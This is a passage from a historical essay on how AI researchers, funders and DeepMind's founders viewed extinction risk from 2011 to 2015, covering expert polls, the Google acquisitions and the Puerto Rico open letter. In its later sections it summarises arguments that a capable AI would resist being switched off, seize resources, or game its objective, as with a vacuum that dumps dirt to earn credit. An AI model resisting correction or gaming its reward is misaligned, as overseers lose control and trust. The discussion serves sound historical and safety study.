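The sample has other weaknesses. Kruel intended to write to hundreds of people and published the answers of 36, so most probably ignored him. Minsky, the first person he contacted, never replied. One expert said his employer, which had bought his company, had rules against taking part. Kruel also added "within 100 years" to the question about extinction after Korb pointed out that humanity is certain to die out eventually, so the earlier and later percentages can't be compared.

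One LessWrong reader worried that XiXiDu's interview questions were loaded and would make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments about the risk. Another critic edited the site's description of the interview series to call it "unreflective, poorly thought-out". XiXiDu replied in *Interview Series On Risks From AI* that he had twice asked the forum to improve the questions and had changed them both times.

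Kruel also hoped to influence the views he was asking about. He reasoned that anyone he wrote to would at least have heard of the risk and might "think twice when they notice something dramatic". He said that one professor had already decided to research the risk. The interviews are most useful for showing the range of views that well-informed people held, but they cannot show how common each view was.

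### The poll of 2012 and 2013

The FHI researchers Müller and Bostrom tried to put numbers on expert opinion. They emailed a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. It asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent between five possible long-term effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom reported these results:

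| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 18% | 2048 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 24% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% | 2040 |

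The 18 percent in the bottom row is the average of the probabilities that experts gave for a catastrophe. People often misread it as the share of experts who expected one. The same average could come from ten experts who all answered 18 percent, none of whom expected a catastrophe, or from eight who answered 5 percent and two who answered 70 percent and did expect one. Müller and Bostrom report only averages for this question, so their paper alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, but they put the raw data on a separate website.

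The overall figure also depends heavily on whom they asked. Two-thirds of the replies came from two groups of people who had attended conferences that Müller had organised or hosted, some of them with Bostrom. People who attend AGI conferences usually think that AGI is possible and important, and some of these respondents had attended a meeting on its risks. The 55 replies from the other two groups, whose members mostly did technical work on AI, averaged about 7 percent.

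The top-cited authors are the best guide to mainstream opinion, but 71 of them did not answer. The average for the whole group would be about 3 percent if those 71 would have averaged 1 percent, and about 17 percent if they would have averaged 20 percent. Sceptics may have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Only three responded, too few to settle anything. Those three expected HLMI somewhat earlier than the average for their groups, but Müller and Bostrom compared only their dates, not their views on catastrophe.

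Nearly 18 percent of respondents said elsewhere on the form that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. They had to assume that HLMI would exist when answering the question about catastrophe, so their answers describe a future they may have considered impossible.

The groups also disagreed about how likely it was that machines far better than any human in most professions would exist within thirty years of HLMI. The median AGI conference participant put the chance at 90 percent, and the median top-cited author put it at 50 percent. This may partly explain their different views of catastrophe, since a machine that stays at human level is much easier to stop.

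Even 8 percent is a high average for the end of humanity or something comparably bad, and it came from some of the most successful researchers in the field. But the same 29 people gave an average of 60 percent to the two good outcomes. They also did not need to know the argument to answer, because the form listed "existential catastrophe" without explaining how one might happen. A researcher who had never heard of Omohundro could have put 5 percent out of caution. The poll is therefore evidence that many of those who replied did not rule the danger out, but it does not show how many could have explained it.

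Earlier polls are even less help. Michie's 1972 poll asked about a machine takeover, but Müller and Bostrom give only dates from the three polls of 2006 to 2011. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said in more than fifty years, and another 41 percent said never. In 2009, 21 participants in an AGI conference gave 2045 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The 35 people who answered at FHI's conference in January 2011 gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI. The Dartmouth answers help to explain why so few researchers studied the danger, since people who think such a machine is impossible or at least fifty years away have little reason to ask whether people could switch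 it off.

### A student in Montreal

Little of this evidence comes from the deep-learning laboratories, although AI companies went on to use their methods. One of the few witnesses is David Krueger, now a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal. In 2012 he watched online lectures on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and realised that superintelligent AI might be only a few decades away. He was already worried about extinction. In 2013 he began a master's degree in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio led one of the world's best deep-learning groups.

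Krueger had expected the experts to have good reasons not to worry, to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or to have given the matter little thought. He found a few who welcomed the replacement, but mostly "they hadn't really thought about it". One evening over drinks, a fellow student asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said it would probably eat the Earth, and recalls that everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

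Krueger told the story more than ten years later, when he was campaigning to stop the development of superintelligence, and he admits that he doesn't remember the conversation well. For years he thought he was the first person to go into AI mainly because of the risk of extinction, but he then learned that Owain Evans, who had once supervised him as an intern, had done so a couple of years earlier. He also places Russell's first public statements on the danger within about a year of Bostrom's 2014 book, but Russell's textbook had discussed human extinction in 2009. A student at the centre of deep learning could evidently miss what was in the standard textbook, which slightly supports Krueger's main point.

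Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that "nobody was really thinking about it", but also that for most of his time in the field the risk was "a taboo topic" that researchers feared would damage their careers. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because people can't avoid a subject they have never heard of. They may describe different years, since Krueger remembers few conversations about the risk before Bostrom's book came out and much more argument afterwards, including a long email debate within Bengio's group.

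Other researchers, at the time or later, described a field that had heard the warnings and didn't believe them. Bentley told Kruel that he and his colleagues were "well aware of the potential risks". Leo Pape, who worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Swiss laboratory, another leading centre for neural networks, told Kruel that people overestimated the risk because of films and because scientists oversold their work. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and that members of the AAAI panel found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

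These accounts are compatible with Krueger's if most researchers had come across the idea in films or in Kurzweil's predictions and dismissed it without thinking about it. Selman thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within about five years of the panel. He said the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work.

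## DeepMind and the first bidding for deep learning, 2010 to 2014

DeepMind was the first major AI company to aim openly at AGI, and its founders already knew the argument that AGI could end humanity. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in London in 2010. All three had a connection to Yudkowsky, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs.

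Two years later, much larger companies began to bid for deep learning experts, because the method had started to work on speech and pictures. Google won the first auction and then bought DeepMind in January 2014.

### The founders

Legg, a New Zealander, had been thinking about superhuman machines the longest. He told TIME in 2023 that he had read one of Kurzweil's books more than twenty years earlier, while working as a software engineer, and had concluded that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. In 2003 he went back to university to study AI in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had devised the AIXI formula. Legg's thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch.

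Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers. Hassabis had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age, programmed a best-selling video game, and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience to prepare for work on AI. Suleyman, a political activist, was a childhood friend of Hassabis.

In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind summarised and quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby describes Hassabis's plan for handling the danger. Hassabis imagined gathering the best scientists in a secluded research centre, like the Manhattan Project, to create a safe superintelligence together. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" scenario. It could work only if one careful team was so far ahead that no rival could hurry it, which gave Hassabis a reason to build AGI himself.

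Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction between fearing the technology and building it. He said it would bring huge benefits, and that the goal was to reduce the harm rather than pause development. But he was looking back after more than ten years, when he had good reason to defend the decision, whereas Legg put his views in writing at the time.

### Legg's interview

In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg and other researchers answered questions about AI risk that Alexander Kruel had emailed them. Kruel asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no disaster interrupted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. His 50 percent date was twelve years earlier than the median in Müller and Bostrom's poll, which began in 2012.

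Kruel also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. He ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind, though he admitted knowing little about engineered diseases.

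Legg's range of 5 to 50 percent was close to an admission that he didn't know. Kruel had also asked only about badly made AI, so Legg's overall estimate may have been lower. Even so, he took seriously at least a 5 percent chance that a mistake in his own field would kill everyone. Readers of later press coverage could easily miss this. A 2017 Business Insider profile, which NZEDGE reposted in *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, quotes him on eventual extinction but omits the percentages that came next.

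Legg thought the people who understood a human-level AI would probably make it significantly superhuman, rather than the machine transforming itself overnight without help. He thought it would be likely to improve itself only after that. In his view, this self-improvement could be very fast, or it could prove impossible because even the best possible program might gain less and less from extra computing power.

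Legg argued for building AGI before solving safety because researchers faced a "chicken and egg issue". They could hardly make a human-level AI safe when they did not agree on what intelligence was or how such an AI would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in the meantime, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until people understood AGI concretely. One reader objected that researchers could study a family of designs and check its safety before building any of them. Legg's position suited the interests of someone starting an AGI company, but Amodei, who had no such company at the time, made a similar complaint that year.

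Legg wanted far more money spent on reducing the risk, but he thought the bigger obstacle was cultural, and that serious study of the danger would stay on the fringe until people expected to see human-level AI in their own lifetimes. When Kruel asked about awareness of the risk, Legg said it was too low, but that raising it could be "a double edged sword". By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start "some kind of arms race". This was before any large company had tried to buy DeepMind, the first big AGI company, which Legg had co-founded.

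He also told Kruel he would be convinced that human-level AI was near if a machine could learn a very wide range of games from the images on the screen and apply what it learned in one game to another. At the end of 2011 he predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by which he meant a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By 2019 researchers had built rough versions of these abilities separately. DeepMind combined several of them in Gato in 2022.

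Legg recalled that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had thought his forecast "pretty crazy". He told TIME that he often raised the arrival of AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they would react, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that talking to him had made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job. Legg later led DeepMind's work on AI safety.

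### Thiel, Tallinn and Musk

Few investors in 2010 would have put money into AGI, so Hassabis sought out Peter Thiel, who already believed in it. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, which Thiel helped to fund. He spoke there in August 2010, and his opening slide showed the name DeepMind in public for the first time.

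He told the audience that some researchers had tried to write down the rules of thought by hand, but that the brain was too subtle for this. Others were trying to copy its wiring, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead. For example, recent research suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them, and a program could do the same.

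Hassabis cared less about the talk than about getting a minute with Thiel. Yudkowsky, the person best known for warning about AGI, introduced them, according to Metz and colleagues. At a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, Hassabis brought up chess, which he knew Thiel loved. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel then became the first major investor in DeepMind, which aimed to build AGI. He and his firm put in £1.4 million of the £2 million it raised.

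Thiel funded both DeepMind and the Singularity Institute, which warned about the dangers of AI and counted him as its largest known donor. He doesn't seem to have seen a conflict. At the 2009 Summit, he had said he was more worried about the singularity taking too long to arrive than about a robot uprising, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. According to Mallaby, he also liked DeepMind because so few other people believed in it.

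Jaan Tallinn was interested for very different reasons. He had begun reading Yudkowsky in 2009 and decided that existential risk was a neglected problem where his money and reputation could make a large difference, as he explained in an interview with Edge. DeepMind, a start-up run by a neuroscientist, was the kind of company he had told Karnofsky he would watch. He did not take part in its first funding round, but invested in the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

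Tallinn went through the argument in the same interview, but he also said that he had become "much more calm", perhaps because he had spent so long around AI companies and knew their people to be well-meaning. Investors do learn things about founders that outsiders can't, but well-meaning people can still give a machine the wrong goal.

Hassabis met Elon Musk about two years after winning over Thiel, at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund. Over lunch in the cafeteria at SpaceX, the rocket company he ran, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that humanity could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of that and was speechless. Whether or not Hassabis meant it to, his warning interested Musk in DeepMind,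 which was itself trying to build AGI. Musk soon invested so that he could be closer to the technology, breaking his own rule against putting money into companies he didn't run.

### What AlexNet did

While DeepMind was raising money from people who believed in AGI, neural networks were becoming useful in ordinary products. Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, told an interviewer for the University of Edinburgh that in 2009 two of his students had made a network slightly better than existing technology at recognising the sounds of speech. By 2012 Google had put a version of it into Android phones, and Android caught up with Apple's voice assistant, Siri.

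The ImageNet contest tested how well programs could name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. Organisers counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. Most entrants hand-designed the visual features their programs looked for.

Two of Hinton's graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network that learned its own features and became known as AlexNet. Small filters slide across the picture and respond to simple patterns such as edges. Further layers combine these into more complex shapes, and the last layer gives a score to each of the 1,000 labels. During training, a program compares the network's scores with the correct label and slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the error, then repeats this with other pictures. *ImageNet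 Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the network had 60 million adjustable numbers and was trained on 1.3 million labelled pictures.

The method was decades old, and the improvement came from having more pictures and faster chips. According to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house on two graphics processors, which are chips made for video games.

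AlexNet won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Its single best guess was still wrong about 40 percent of the time on pictures from the 2010 contest. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results simply from faster chips and larger collections of pictures, which suggested that any company with plenty of both could make further progress.

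AlexNet's result was strong evidence about how fast machines might improve, and many of Kruel's respondents had based their lack of concern on their views about that speed. Omohundro's argument gave no particular reason to find AlexNet itself alarming, since a program that labels photographs does not plan.

### The auction of three people

Yu Kai, a researcher at the Chinese internet company Baidu, had met Hinton at a conference and quickly recognized AlexNet's value. Baidu offered Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever $12 million to join, according to Metz and colleagues. "We did not know how much we were worth," Hinton said. He turned the offer down, but it made him wonder what other companies would pay.

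The three set up a company called DNNresearch, with no other staff, because buyers pay far more for companies than they pay in salaries. Hinton put the difference at about tenfold. They held the auction in December 2012 in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, during the main annual conference on neural networks.

Four companies took part: Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind was only two years old and soon dropped out. Metz and colleagues, who saw documents from the auction, give this account of the bidding:

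| Price reached | What happened |
|---|---|
| $20 million, then $25 million | The large companies kept raising their bids |
| Over $30 million | Microsoft withdrew |
| $37 million | Microsoft came back, and later withdrew again |
| $42 million, then $43 million | Only Google and Baidu remained |
| $44 million | Hinton and his students stopped the auction |

All three wanted to work for Google, so they stopped the bidding while the price was still rising. Google paid nearly $15 million per person. The University of Toronto announced the sale on 12 March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*, and said the research had implications for speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding.

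### The company laboratories

Google already had a deep-learning group, Google Brain, which Andrew Ng and the engineer Jeff Dean helped start in 2011. In June 2012 the group reported that one of its networks had learned to recognise cats from unlabelled YouTube images. Hinton joined the group after the auction.

The losing companies kept investing in deep learning. Baidu opened a deep learning institute under Yu in 2013 and hired Ng as its chief scientist in May 2014. Facebook started an AI laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had once worked in Hinton's group. Communications of the ACM cited LeCun as an example of a neural-network pioneer who worked for both a university and a company. By early 2014, American and Chinese companies were competing for a small group of researchers, most of whom had learned the subject in a few university laboratories.

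AI risk seems to have played no part in these decisions, except possibly at DeepMind. Metz and colleagues report no discussion of it among the large bidders. Peter Norvig and Moshe Looks, both at Google, knew the argument for AI risk, but neither appears in their account of the auction. The companies had enough commercial reason to bid, since neural networks were already improving their products.

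Hinton's own reasons were not about safety either. A few years later, Bostrom asked him why he did the research when he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". His fear was about how people would use AI, not about losing control of it. He thought human-level AI was much further away than Legg did.

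### Google buys DeepMind

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he believed this was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, the auction changed his mind. Hassabis saw that rich companies would pay whatever it took for the best researchers, and he decided he had to sell. By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind.

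Hodson disagrees that Hassabis had to sell, reporting that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. Mallaby describes a company increasingly short of money. By late 2012, Thiel had refused to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. *Book review* calls the complaint about being too mainstream "bizarre" for 2012, but it's easier to understand given that, around the same time, three academics with no product sold their company for $44 million. Rosa Del Mar's *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, adds that computing and salary costs were rising, and that Hassabis wanted to spend more time on science and less on raising funds.

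Mallaby is probably the better guide to what Hassabis was thinking. He talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, whereas Hassabis refused Hodson's interview requests. But as a condition of Mallaby's access, Hassabis could veto direct quotations, and the story of a scientist who sold his company to get back to his research is flattering.

By then DeepMind had built an impressive program that learned to play old Atari video games, such as Breakout and Space Invaders, from the images on the screen and the score. The program started with no knowledge of how to play, tried different moves, and repeated those that raised the score. In Breakout, the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The program eventually learned to send the ball behind the wall, where it would knock out many bricks in a row. This was only half of what Legg had told Kruel he was waiting for, because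 DeepMind had to train the program afresh for each game. Hodson notes that the program would have failed even at Breakout if someone had moved the bat slightly higher.

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, saw a demonstration and wanted to buy DeepMind. Mallaby suggests that Musk may have prompted Page's interest by boasting to him about his own investment in the company. If so, Musk helped bring about the sale that he then tried to prevent with his own bid in early 2014.

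On 26 January 2014, The Information reported Google's purchase of DeepMind and put the price at more than $500 million. Hodson gives $600 million, Metz and colleagues give $650 million, and The Guardian reported £400 million, or about $660 million at the exchange rate then. According to Hodson, the early investors made about fifty times their money.

According to Metz and colleagues, the founders had set two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI it developed. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept the conditions.

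Tallinn told The Guardian much the same. He understood that Google's offer was not the highest and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised an ethics and safety board, but he said he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations. Mallaby gives other reasons. Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power. It looked doubtful that Musk could raise enough money without Thiel.

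These reasons are compatible, and nobody has published the rival offers, so it's hard to say how much the founders gave up for safety. But the conditions show that they acted on the risk argument as well as talking about it. They had wanted to prevent a single powerful company from controlling AGI, and when they sold to one, they tried to keep some control by contract.

### The ethics board and the attempt to leave

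Hodson reports that in the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which London barristers had drafted. On paper, it gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, and stopped Google from taking over the intellectual property on its own. Hodson attributes this to an unnamed person familiar with the deal. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board, so it may have been independent of Google but not of DeepMind.

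The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, and within four months both were backing a rival laboratory, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then double-crossed him.

In January 2016 Hassabis told The Guardian that the board was "progressing very well", and that its purpose so far was mainly to educate its members. A year later, DeepMind still would not say who the members were or what they discussed. Bostrom defended the secrecy. He thought it was more important for a board concerned with the long term to do its work well than to do it quickly, and he knew of no other case in which a large company had let a small one set up such a check on it. But outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever restrained anyone.

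Oversight at DeepMind was easier to see in a separate, public group of reviewers that Suleyman set up in 2016 for the company's work with British hospitals. He promised then that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or products. One reviewer, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was mostly for show, according to people who spoke to Hodson. The panel's chairman disagreed and said its members could speak freely in public. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, and the hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent.

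By then the founders had been negotiating for years to loosen Google's control of the whole company. They wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the negotiations, and DeepMind's managers told staff in April 2021. Two years later, as ChatGPT threatened its business, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. The journalist Parmy Olson reported the negotiations in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, and later told the story in her book *Supremacy* (2024).

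## The risk reaches the public, 2014 and 2015

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, someone following AI news could easily miss the argument that AI might escape human control. A year later, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all publicly warned about this risk, and thousands of people were signing an open letter about AI research. Many leading researchers disliked the attention, and they replied by explaining, more fully than most had before, how they understood the argument and why they rejected it.

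### Hawking, Bostrom and Musk

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had begun to speak about the danger at a conference panel in 2013. In spring 2014 he reached a far larger audience with an article in The Independent, written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They opened with *Transcendence*, a new Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, and warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Who controls AI would matter in the short term, they wrote, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

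The four scientists asked readers to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. They argued that humanity was in effect replying that it would leave the lights on, since hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. Self-driving cars and Siri were, in their view, symptoms of an "IT arms race". They explained the intelligence explosion, but not why a machine would harm anyone if nobody had built it to be hostile.

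Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that summer, supplied the missing reasoning. He argued that AI might go from human level to far beyond it very quickly, and that a machine with the wrong goal could then cause human extinction. He also argued that choosing a better goal is harder than it sounds. Burden et al. summarise one of his examples, in which designers try to stop a machine from turning the Earth into paperclips by telling it to make exactly a million and then shut down. The machine can never be certain that it has made a million, because it may have miscounted or its hardware may have failed. Each recount makes it slightly more certain, so it has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment.

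Gates and Musk praised Bostrom's book. In a review excerpted in Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Edward Moore Geist said Bostrom was offering "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist". He wanted extraordinary evidence for such an extraordinary claim, because researchers had struggled to make machines that showed any intelligence at all. But he agreed it was time to take the ethics and policy of AI seriously.

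Musk did the most to get the risk into the news. Demis Hassabis had alerted him to it about two years earlier. At MIT in October 2014, Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. The University of Georgia's AI Institute (2015), which printed his remarks at length, thought he had arguably set off the flurry of articles that followed.

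Hawking then said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because machines could redesign themselves much faster than people evolve. Gates said he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. By March 2015, Fortune (2015) was quoting all three men in an article about experts who disagreed with them.

### What Russell argued

Unlike Hawking, Musk and Gates, Russell was an AI researcher, so critics couldn't call him an outsider to the field. He set out his view on the website Edge in November 2014, in reply to *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier had compared the fear of superintelligence to religious belief in an all-powerful being and an end of days. He asked his audience to imagine cheap drones that fly around killing people. He said it would make little difference whether terrorists, teenagers or an AI sent them, so society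 should worry about the drones rather than the algorithm.

The Future of Humanity Institute reproduced the core of Russell's reply. He wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By this he meant decisions whose expected results score well on the machine's utility function, which a human designer has presumably specified. That function may not match human values, because nobody can state those values precisely. Like Omohundro, Russell expected any sufficiently capable machine to protect itself and acquire resources.

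Russell then gave a mathematical reason why a small omission can do great damage. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, software that runs a factory might affect ten things, of which its designers score only output and cost. One of the other eight is the amount of waste in the river. If dumping waste cuts costs even slightly, the software will dump as much as it can, because nothing in its score counts against doing so. The designers can add river waste to the score, but seven things will still be unscored.

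Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell thought a highly capable system could do irreversible harm in this way if it were connected to the internet, and through it to most of the world's infrastructure. Lanier's example doesn't cover that case, because a government can restrict one dangerous kind of drone much more easily than it can restrict everything a machine could reach online.

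Russell wanted AI researchers to change their aim from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He thought they should treat alignment as part of their job, as nuclear fusion researchers treat containment. He did not want to stop AI research and, unlike Musk, he wasn't asking for regulation. He considered regulating basic research impractical and misdirected, and wrote that nobody in the field was calling for it.

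### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation whose president was Tegmark, brought AI researchers and people worried about existential risk together in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included Russell, Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind. It also included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who in 2009 had reported that leading researchers were sceptical that humans would lose control of AI.

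The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. Sessions covered jobs, law, and how and when human-level AI might arrive. A three-hour session asked whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Musk, Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn spoke, and Shane Legg, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the panel. These ideas had once been discussed mainly at the Singularity Summits, but the president of AAAI and Google's general counsel attended this conference.

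The institute released its open letter on 11 January with over 70 signatories, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The letter, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asks for more research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

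The letter refers only to "potential pitfalls" and does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. It does not call for a slowdown or government action. A researcher who cared only about safer self-driving cars could sign it without hesitation.

The stronger claims were in an attached document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later republished as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). About half of it deals with near-term issues such as unemployment, weapons, and who pays when a driverless car crashes. Its simplest example of a badly chosen goal is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns credit for the dirt it collects, so it keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up again.

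In the long-term half, Russell and his co-authors repeat the argument that a machine pursuing a task has reason to avoid being switched off. They call for research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction. They discuss superintelligence last, quoting both the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and a Stanford project's question about whether people could lose control.

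Russell and colleagues justify this work by comparing it to home insurance, which makes sense if the homeowner thinks the chance of a fire is more than negligible, even without expecting one. They add that confident predictions that a technology will fail have often been wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They asked only for a modest investment in research, and the insurance comparison doesn't justify more than that.

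Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, all signed. So did Ilya Sutskever and Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. GiveWell, whose staff had attended the conference, wasn't sure how many signatories thought they were endorsing research on loss of control. If many didn't, GiveWell reasoned, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was itself a reason to worry. Several signatories publicly dismissed the danger, so not everyone who signed accepted the argument.

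### Musk's $10 million

Four days after the letter came out, the institute announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk said that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed. Press coverage was less sober, as in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

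The money was about ten times the yearly budget of MIRI or FHI, though less than a quarter of what Google had paid for Hinton and two of his students. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how the institute set aside about $6 million for the first grants, received nearly 300 applications and funded 37 projects. Dario Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the applications, and it added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded.

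Three of the projects tried to make machines learn what people want from how they behave. Another, at MIRI, dealt with superintelligence, and others covered weapons, the economy, and how an AI system could explain its decisions. GiveWell called this the first formal call for proposals in the field, but noted that it had attracted too little work on deep learning. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because the grants were small for the effort involved. As a result, the first large sum for AI safety funded little research on deep learning, which companies were competing to buy.

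### The researchers' replies

Many researchers first heard of the letter through headlines such as "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence". Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, quoted that headline in an essay arguing that a machine takeover was a science-fiction trope that would probably never come true. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* praised the letter as even-handed and attacked the journalists who covered it.

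**Andrew Ng**, by then chief scientist at Baidu, gave the most famous reply. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people might settle Mars in hundreds of years and find it crowded and polluted, but nobody could do anything useful about that now, and that evil AI might likewise be hundreds or thousands of years away. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he said he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

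Ng's reply assumes that the danger is very distant and that early work on it is useless. His own research counts against the second assumption. Russell and colleagues suggested that a machine might learn human values by observing people's choices and working out what they prefer, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The papers they cited for it included a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. Russell later offered a different comparison, saying that AI researchers were like people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

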